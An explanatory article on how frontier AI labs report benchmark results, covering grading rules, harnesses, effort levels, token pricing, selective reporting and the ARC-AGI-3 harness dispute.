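# How frontier AI labs report benchmark results: score tables, performance-versus-cost plots, and what each leaves out

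## What a benchmark score measures, and why one model now has many

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what an AI model can do. When a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google releases a model, it publishes the model's scores on a dozen or so benchmarks, usually next to the scores of its older models and its competitors' models. The company picks the benchmarks, runs most of the tests and draws the charts. For years, companies reported these results in a table with one score per model on each benchmark. Many releases now also include charts that plot scores against the cost of achieving them, because a current model has several scores on the same benchmark.

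### From one task to a percentage

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, is graded mechanically. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, each task comes from a real problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a programmer later fixed. The programmer submitted the fix with unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Others pass on both and are used to catch fixes that break something else.

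Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes how a run works. The model receives the text of the problem report and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The evaluator applies the patch and runs both sets of tests. The task counts as solved only if the patch passes every test, with no partial credit. *UTBoost* (2025), a paper on the quality of these tests, defines the score as the percentage of tasks whose patch passes both sets.

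The full SWE-bench benchmark has 2,294 tasks, but labs have mostly quoted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that people checked by hand. Each of those 500 tasks is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a model that solves 400 scores 80%. The SWE-bench team's first baseline, in October 2023, scored 1.96% on the full set, or about 45 tasks.

A score of 80% here means that four in five patches passed these tests, which doesn't show that the patches were good or that the model could do four fifths of a programmer's job. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers whether they would accept patches that had passed the automatic grading. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

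Other benchmarks need other graders. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of the labs, lists several in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* methodology. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, it runs each task three times and uses a test suite to check the result, so the score is a success rate over 198 attempts. On HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 hard questions with open answers, a second language model judges whether each answer matches the correct one. The headline score on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, is an Elo rating, as used in chess, rather than a percentage. Graders compare the output of pairs of models, and the ratings are calculated from those comparisons. Only the gap between two ratings carries meaning.

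### What a score belongs to

"Model X scores 80%" is shorthand for the result of a particular combination of model version, harness, effort level, task version and grader. Changing any of these can change the score.

Even the model version behind a score can be unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Fable 5.1 has safeguards that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users, relaxes some of them. Anthropic therefore has to state which of the two it ran for each test. A score can also include answers from a second model, because when a safeguard flags a request, the system may send it to another, usually less capable model, called a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial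 Analysis tested an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answered roughly 8 percent of the tasks instead. Artificial Analysis counted those answers, so the published score for Fable 5 partly reflects the performance of Opus 4.8.

The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. It supplies prompts and tools, handles memory, and limits time and turns. A model needs very little of this to answer questions, but to repair code it needs a harness that lets it open files, run commands and read the results. The choice of harness can change a score greatly. On HAL, a Princeton site that compares AI agents, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 77.78% on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark with the Claude Code harness and 42.22% with the CORE-Agent harness.

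The tasks in a benchmark also change, often while its name stays the same. Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index, a composite index, which combines results from several benchmarks into a single number. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on it at its highest effort level, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* page now lists a score of 44 for the same model at the same effort level. The score dropped because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the index with different tests, so anyone who compares a July score with a December score without checking the version will wrongly conclude that the model got worse.

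The benchmark FrontierCode shows how much a grader's rules matter. It grades whether a model's code is correct and whether the model changed only what it had to. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reproduces an example from FrontierCode's developer, Cheng-Yuan Lee. At its lowest effort level, Opus 5 fixed a problem by changing a single character, while at a higher level it solved the same problem but also rewrote 34 surrounding lines. A grader that only ran tests could have passed both solutions, but FrontierCode counts the extra rewriting as an error.

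### Tokens, prices and effort levels

Effort is the newest part of the combination, and understanding it requires knowing about tokens, the units of text in which providers count and bill model use. Anthropic's *Pricing* page puts a token at about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. Labs quote prices per million tokens, at different rates for input and output. Input tokens are everything the model reads, including instructions, files and the results of commands. Output tokens are everything it writes, including reasoning that the user may never see.

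Providers charge a third price for cached input, which is text they have already processed and stored. A model working through a long task rereads the whole conversation at every step, so most of its input is cached and billed at a discount. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, a fortieth of the normal input price. In Anthropic's example for the cheaper Opus 5, a coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs 25 cents for the input and 37.5 cents for the output. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the input costs 7 cents. A model's cost per task is the total price of the tokens it uses on a benchmark task, averaged across tasks.

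An effort level is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Claude models have up to five: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that the model skips reasoning on simple tasks at low, and always reasons at max, with no limit on depth. Anthropic's *Effort* page describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects every token the model writes, so a lower level also means fewer and shorter tool calls. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet 5, and there is even less reason to expect "high" at one company to match "high" at another.

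Run a benchmark once at each level and there are five results. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page has them for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026:

| Effort level | Intelligence Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
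| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

These are all scores of GPT-6 Astra, so a reader who wants a single score has to say how long they are willing to wait and how much they are willing to pay. Moving from low to medium, the default setting, adds nine points for less than twice the tokens. Moving from high to max adds two points and more than doubles the tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a wider range of token use for Claude Fable 5.1, with an elevenfold spread in output tokens and scores from 58 to 66 on the version of the index then in use.

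A model's rank on a benchmark can depend on the effort level it is run at. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the model's Elo ratings on AA-Briefcase as 1223, 1470, 1606, 1693 and 1720, from low to max. At its top three levels, Opus 5 beats every other model that Artificial Analysis had tested at the time. At medium it is just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (1505), and at low it is also behind the Chinese model GLM-5.2 (1254), with both of those models run at max.

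More effort does not always raise the score. The Decoder noticed that on two of the benchmarks in Anthropic's launch charts, Opus 5 scored slightly lower at max effort than at xhigh, while costing more.

### Where results appear and who ran the test

Most readers first see a score in the launch post, the web page where a lab announces a model and its headline results. The lab has usually tested its own model. With the model, the lab also publishes a system card, a longer document that gives evaluation methods and safety results. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and its capabilities section starts on page 166, after the chapters on dangerous uses, safeguards and alignment. In that section, Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations in-house and generally took figures for other companies' models from those companies' published results or from public leaderboards.

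Benchmark owners often keep their own leaderboards, but they don't always run every test themselves. The SWE-bench team, for example, accepts entries from others and marks the runs it performed or checked directly. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, publishes scores it has verified. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the model's ARC-AGI-2 scores as 90.4% at max effort and 88.3% at high effort. For the newer ARC-AGI-3, it lists only a high-effort score, 30.2%, because the testing window was too short for a second run. Independent testers such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI run many labs' models themselves, which makes their figures easier to compare, but they need early access from the labs to have results ready on launch day.

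One table can draw on nearly all of these. In the footnotes to its announcement of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic credits the model's score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, to Zapier, which runs the benchmark. It credits the rivals' scores to Zapier's public leaderboard. For a science benchmark in the same table, GPT-6 Astra's score comes from OpenAI. Anthropic also reran its older model Opus 5 on that benchmark and got 29.0%, compared with 30.0% on the public leaderboard. The two scores are consistent, since the standard error is at least 3.5 points.

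### The table and the plot

The table on Anthropic's page for Claude Fable 5.2 covers 14 benchmarks and five models. Three of its rows read:

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% (xhigh) | 32.4% (xhigh) | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% (medium) |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 56.3% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench | 51.4% | 31.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |

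Each cell has one score, at the model's highest available effort level unless Anthropic notes otherwise. A reader can quickly see that Fable 5.2 leads on the two coding benchmarks and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on business workflows. The table doesn't show what any of these scores cost, or what the models would have scored one effort level lower. Anthropic itself advises Fable 5.2 customers to start at high, and to use max only to test the limits of the model's performance or for the occasional job where neither delay nor expense matters.

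Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the launch post of July 2026, has charts that fill this gap. *Claude Opus 5*, a post on the vendor blog claudefa.st, counts nine with the same layout: score on the vertical axis, dollars per task on the horizontal, and a curve for each model running through its effort levels from low to max. These charts support claims that a table cannot, such as Anthropic's statement that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Opus 5 passed Fable 5's best result at just over a third of the cost. They take more space than a table because each covers only one benchmark. A footnote to the chart for Frontier-Bench v0.1, a coding benchmark, gives much of the setup behind its scores: an internal run, a named harness (mini-SWE-agent), the average of five attempts per task, and Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Opus 5 and Fable 5.

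Labs now publish cost plots as well as score tables. The Opus 5 launch also included a comparison with Fable 5 across 13 benchmarks, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026). Anthropic had built its June launch post for Fable 5 around a table, and it returned to that format for the Fable 5.2 page. OpenAI made cost a selling point in its own right when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September, claiming that the model holds most of the "cost-efficiency frontier" on coding and professional work.

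## How labs choose which benchmarks to report

Each lab chooses which benchmarks go into a launch post, and the list changes from one release to the next. A lab may drop a benchmark because every good model now passes it, because a harder version exists, or because its own model did badly. Outsiders can often recognise the first two reasons, but they can't distinguish a benchmark dropped because of a bad result from one the lab never ran.

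### Why benchmarks come and go

Saturation is the easiest reason to verify for leaving out a benchmark. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) uses published scores to compare Indian models with four frontier models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Agarwal and Jain found no published scores for the frontier models on MMLU, MATH-500, HumanEval or MBPP, which are older tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The best Indian models score between 90.6 and 98.6 on these tests.

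Labs can keep reporting a benchmark after it saturates. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra still includes GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which all six models in the table score between 92.6% and 96.0%. The post also opens by presenting Astra's scores at or near 100% on three benchmarks as an achievement.

Labs often switch to a harder version of a benchmark. In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A month later, OpenAI reported 37.3% for the same model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Sometimes the new version also addresses a doubt about the old one. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A model may have read about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version,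 although some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules.

Labs also abandon benchmarks that turn out to be faulty. OpenAI, for example, stopped using SWE-bench Verified and gave two tasks as examples of unreliable grading. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that checks benchmark tasks for errors. The agent had flagged both of OpenAI's examples, and the paper cites OpenAI's decision as support for its method.

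Labs also appear to favor benchmarks that fit their products. This is hard to distinguish from favoring benchmarks with good results, because a lab has a strong incentive to train hardest for the tasks it plans to sell. OpenAI promotes Astra for computer use and professional work, and its post puts the tables for these first. The same post quotes business partners about their own results. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and the trading firm Jane Street both call Astra state-of-the-art on their internal benchmarks, but neither gives a number.

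Labs report some results on benchmarks they built themselves. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic highlighted results on BioMysteryBench, its own biology benchmark, when it released Claude Fable 5. An internal benchmark can cover work that no public one does, and its questions are less likely to have leaked onto the web, but nobody else can rerun it unless the lab releases the tasks.

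Running benchmarks can cost too much for a university or a small developer. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite $26,000 for running Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at its most efficient setting, and $40,000 for running nine models through nine benchmarks once on HAL, the Princeton site. They also cite an estimate that the cost of benchmarking frontier models grows three- to eighteenfold a year. Cost is a weak explanation for why a large lab doesn't report a score for its own flagship model, but a better one for why it doesn't test a competitor's.

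A lab may also omit a benchmark because its model scored poorly. Readers can't tell this from the score table, since the benchmark would also be missing if the lab had never run it. Outsiders can learn of the poor score only if somebody else tests the model or an employee discloses it.

### Forty rows for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced Astra on September 3, 2026, with nine tables of results. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that different research teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several numbers had changed within hours. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of each model's performance.

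One of the changes was to a competitor's score. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and later back to 87.8%. According to Epoch AI, Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public. The percentages match scores out of the 41 private problems, so the drop to 78% came from four problems.

The count below uses the later version of the post. The tables also include OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, so "competitor" means any model from Anthropic or Google.

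| Table | Rows | Labelled internal | No competitor score | Astra behind a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Professional | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Academic | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Science and health | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Alignment | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Long context | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Abstract reasoning | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
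| **Total** | **40** | **8** | **13** | **5** |

Some of OpenAI's own tests are not labeled "internal". The post describes at least two of these as in-house work: the new version of ExploitBench and a test of whether a model attacks targets outside its assignment. The two long-context rows also use a benchmark whose name includes "OpenAI".

The 13 rows without a competitor's score show at most that Astra beats Sol. One of them, Impossible ExploitGym, has no comparison at all, only a score of 100% for Astra. OpenAI explains some of the gaps in a footnote, saying that Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 refuse most of the questions in three biology and chemistry benchmarks. The footnote doesn't explain why Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also have no scores on these benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the only Google model in the tables, has scores in eight of the 40 rows.

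Astra leads in 21 of the 27 rows that allow a comparison and ties with Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-1. Its clearest loss is on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, where it scores 57.2% with tools and Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%. Sol, Astra's predecessor, has no score in that row, so a reader can't tell whether Astra improved. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Astra scores 61.2, behind all three Claude models and barely ahead of Sol at 60.9. The other three losses are on coding benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

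OpenAI published results that put its new model behind Anthropic's, including one on an index meant to summarise general ability. This counts against the idea that labs show only their wins. But all five losses are on benchmarks that other organisations own, and Artificial Analysis publishes its index anyway, so leaving it out would have hidden little. Astra leads in all four of the rows labelled internal that include a competitor. This is weak evidence of bias, because if Astra led in those rows at the same rate as in the others (17 of 23), it would still lead in all four about 30% of the time.

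GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work that OpenAI published in 2025, is missing from all nine tables. Artificial Analysis included its own version of GDPval in version 4.3.2 of its index, but not in version 5.0.1. OpenAI may have doubted the benchmark's quality. Wang and colleagues checked 220 of its tasks and flagged major faults in 80 and minor faults in another 95. OpenAI may also have preferred newer tests such as AutomationBench, or Astra may have done badly. The launch post gives no reason, and the omission alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

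### What "not reported" can mean

Wang and colleagues chose part of their sample by looking for benchmarks that several labs report, since this might suggest that a benchmark is not just one company's favourite. They took the headline tables from the release reports of five models from March and April 2026: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. After merging different names for the same test, they kept the benchmarks that at least two reports cited, then removed duplicates and tests outside their scope by hand.

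They reason that several developers had independently chosen these benchmarks. The choices may not have been fully independent, because a company that wants to compare its model with Anthropic's or OpenAI's has a good reason to use tests on which those labs have already published scores. The threshold of two reports out of five is also low, and even the leading labs overlap only in part. Agarwal and Jain found scores on BrowseComp, which measures how well a model finds information on the web, for three of their four frontier models, and any cybersecurity scores for only two.

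A popular benchmark can still be flawed. The auditing agent found major faults in 137 of the 500 tasks it checked from Humanity's Last Exam. Some of these will be false alarms, since human reviewers fully confirmed only 73% of a sample of 56 major findings from several benchmarks.

Agarwal and Jain's tables for seven fields cover 30 benchmarks. The entry for the best Indian model is "not reported" on 19 of them, and the entry for the best frontier model is on seven. Agarwal and Jain use the phrase to mean only that they found no public score. The developer may not have run the test, may have run it and kept the result private, may have left it out for strategic reasons, or may have a model to which the test doesn't apply. They don't try to separate these cases, because the public record doesn't allow it.

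Four of the seven missing frontier scores are on saturated tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Treating those gaps as signs of weakness would wrongly imply that Indian models lead the world in elementary coding. It is safer to treat the 19 missing Indian scores as signs of weakness in some fields than in others. The Indian scores that exist on Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp are far behind those of frontier models, but there are no Indian cybersecurity scores to compare.

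Occasionally, a later publication supplies a score that a lab left out. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol had the study's highest score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, at 73.0%, and Anthropic had published no score for Opus 5. OpenAI's September tables list both models on DeepSWE v1.1, with Opus 5 at 73.7% and Sol at 72.7%. Anthropic therefore doesn't seem to have omitted the benchmark to hide a bad result.

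### How selection creates a lead

A lab can make its model look better than an equally good one by choosing which benchmarks to report, even if every score is correct. Two models that are equally good overall will still score differently on any one benchmark, partly by chance and partly because they have different strengths. Suppose the differences on 20 benchmarks are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. If one of the labs publishes all 20 results, its average lead will usually be within 0.7 points of zero, but if it publishes only the eight most favorable to its model, the expected average lead is about 2.8 points.

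The second figure comes from the expected size of the largest values in a random sample. Among 20 draws from a normal distribution, the eight highest lie on average 1.87, 1.41, 1.13, 0.92, 0.75, 0.59, 0.45 and 0.31 standard deviations above the mean. The average of these eight is 0.93, and 0.93 times 3 points is 2.8. The same method shows what milder or harsher selection does:

| Benchmarks reported, out of 20 | Expected average lead between two equal models |
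|---|---|
| All 20 | 0 points |
| Best 16 | 1.0 points |
| Best 12 | 1.9 points |
| Best 8 | 2.8 points |
| Best 4 | 4.0 points |

The selected table would also look one-sided. With 20 independent results, the lab has an 87% chance of being ahead on at least eight, and it can then show eight wins and no losses. Selection inflates a real lead in the same way, so a model that is truly 2 points better would appear 4.8 points better.

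Real launches are probably less extreme. The calculation assumes that the lab knows both models' scores before it chooses, and that it can drop any benchmark without anyone noticing. It also treats the 20 results as independent, whereas a model that does well on one coding benchmark tends to do well on others. Still, selection could easily explain Astra's leads over its nearest competitor of 0.3 points on DeepSWE and 0.7 on GPQA Diamond, though it could hardly explain the 12-point lead on Terminal-Bench Science.

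If a model's leads are due to chance, they will shrink when someone reruns the tests. If they come from real strengths, a rerun will confirm them all, but it would still be a mistake to conclude that the model is better in general.

A lab can also choose which of its scores to report for a single benchmark. OpenAI says the scores in its tables are the highest at any effort level. If five levels performed equally well, reporting the highest of five runs would raise the score by about 1.2 standard deviations of the run-to-run variation. Meta went further with Llama 4 in 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Meta had earlier denied reports that it had inflated the scores.

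### A test for selective reporting

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a large collection of scores to look for signs that labs train for the benchmarks they publish, or publish the ones that make their models look better. Their statistical model places AI models and benchmarks on one scale, which lets them estimate an AI model's capability from whichever benchmarks it was tested on. If labs do either, their models should seem more capable on the benchmarks they publish than on the rest.

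To check this, the researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight labs had publicly reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tended to be newer and harder. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks, which they compared with ten others. They estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group, and repeated the estimates with different benchmarks as the fixed point of the scale.

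Models were 0.12 units more capable on the optimized-for group, equal to between two and three months of progress at the paper's estimated pace of 0.55 units a year. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each fixed point. The p-values, which are the shares of random splits with a gap at least as large, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that labs optimize for benchmarks or report them strategically.

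This is some reassurance against large distortions, but the test is weak for detecting the kind of selection described above. With 19 benchmarks, it could easily miss a moderate effect, and the gap it did find is in the direction critics would expect. The definition of "optimized-for" also pools all the labs. If one lab reports only the benchmarks that suit it and a second lab reports only a different set, both sets count as optimized-for, so the comparison doesn't show what each lab left out.

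Many of the scores come from Epoch AI's own runs or from outside leaderboards, which may include results that a lab chose not to publish. The test can therefore show whether models do better on the kinds of benchmark that labs report, but it provides little evidence about whether a particular launch table is flattering. The data also exclude labs' internal tests. And because the method estimates how difficult each benchmark is, it can't detect a boost shared by all models. If every lab had trained equally hard for the reported benchmarks, those benchmarks would have looked easier.

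Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the five authors. The paper's other results suggest that a lab could make its own models look best by choosing which accurate scores to report. Claude models did better than the method predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places in pictures, while Gemini models did the reverse.

Epoch AI has also checked the accuracy of published scores by comparing developers' own GPQA figures with its standardised runs, for models released between 2023 and 2025. Most agreed closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. At least on this benchmark, then, readers have more reason to worry about which scores a lab leaves out than about the accuracy of those it reports.

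### FrontierMath and o3

When a lab pays for a benchmark that someone else runs, the public may not be told about the funding, as happened with FrontierMath. Epoch AI announced this collection of original, very difficult mathematics problems in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. Under their agreement, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it.

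The permission came shortly before OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. *Nobody's Perfect* reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said in the livestream that o3 could get over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a great deal of computing power on each answer. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership, but not its terms.

Epoch AI set out the terms of its FrontierMath agreement with OpenAI only after criticism in January 2025. According to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50, still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI was free to test any company's models and publish the results. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before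 setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI had also promised verbally not to train on the material. In a statement in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI employees had publicly called the benchmark "strongly held out", a phrase that suggests the lab had kept well away from it.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch AI tested the public version and published a score of about 10% on April 18. Epoch AI said its score might have differed from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a stronger harness, more computing power, or a different selection of problems. An earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems, while the version Epoch AI used had 290.

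Branford and Kraft argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking and "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The secrecy was a serious failure, and a verbal promise is poor protection for a test. But none of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and differences in setup could explain the lower score without cheating. OpenAI clearly did announce a result from a setup that customers didn't get, on a benchmark whose answers it could largely see, while the public didn't know about that access.

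Epoch AI kept the right to publish unwelcome results and has used it. Its FrontierMath page now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a major revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI's tables for Astra report a score of 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, with no footnote about who funded the benchmark.

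## How one entry in a score table is produced

After picking a benchmark, a lab has to decide how to run it. In OpenAI's tables for Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic gives the same figure in its system card and describes the run behind it. Anthropic used its own coding tool, Claude Code, as the harness and set effort to max. It gave the model 15 attempts at each of the 66 tasks and averaged the 990 results. A different choice at any step could have changed the score, and labs don't always make the same choices for every model in the same row of a table.

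### Which model ran

Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on the same test, 5.1 points more than Fable 5.1, although the two have identical weights. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. More probably, Fable's safeguards interfered with some tasks.

A table with one column for both products can therefore mislead. OpenAI's tables have columns for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but a footnote says that the Fable scores on two benchmarks come from Mythos. One of these is ExploitGym, where models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The Fable 5.1 column shows 30.4% on ExploitGym, but a Fable customer would probably get a much lower score, because the safeguards exist to block this kind of work. Mythos is still the better comparison for Astra, since OpenAI also tested Astra without its production safeguards.

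Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 puts a variant's score in the same cell as the main model's. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, the Fable 5.2 cell lists 74.6% and 75.3%, with the second labelled Mythos 5.2.

The model a lab tests is sometimes different from the one it releases. In a well-known case from April 2025, Meta submitted a conversation-tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That version ranked near the top, but it wasn't the one people could download.

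### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can matter. The benchmark consists of simple puzzle games without instructions. A model has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and complete each level. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. The harness prompts the model for each action and determines what the model retains from earlier turns.

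OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traces GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to this memory. Sol writes private reasoning before it acts, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to figure out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol lost the record of its early experiments.

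OpenAI reran the games through its Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers, with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. Compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long, whereas the official harness cuts off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output tokens fell to about a sixth because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each move. OpenAI gave no dollar costs. Sol's better-known score of 7.8% comes from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses a different, semi-private set of games, so the increase to 38.3% should be measured from 13.3%.

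ARC Prize used a plain harness because it wanted to measure the model's general intelligence and exclude the human intelligence that goes into a task-specific system, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A shared harness also makes models easier to compare, because a gap between two labs' scores can't come from one lab having built better software around its model.

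OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about the games, so they are harder to dismiss than a hand-crafted harness. OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning available and uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. A test that deletes that reasoning therefore runs the model under conditions its customers rarely encounter. Using the same harness for every lab may also put some labs at a disadvantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

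François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any API customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when labs use different settings, but considered it acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the lab's own features for managing context, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists all twelve results, with the cost of each run:

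| Effort level | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, for $26,098, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, for $18,817. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than it did at max effort with the Standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

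Unusually, max effort was the cheapest setting on both harnesses, probably because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns to finish it. The drop on the Standard harness from 35.2% at "none" to 17.5% at "low" is harder to explain. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the drop could be a real effect or an unlucky run. Its testing policy still sets a limit of $10,000 per run, which all twelve runs exceeded.

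OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% in its launch table, next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that Astra ran on the Responses API harness with two changed settings, but not that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8%. Opus 5's score also depends on its harness. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with one that Nvidia built.

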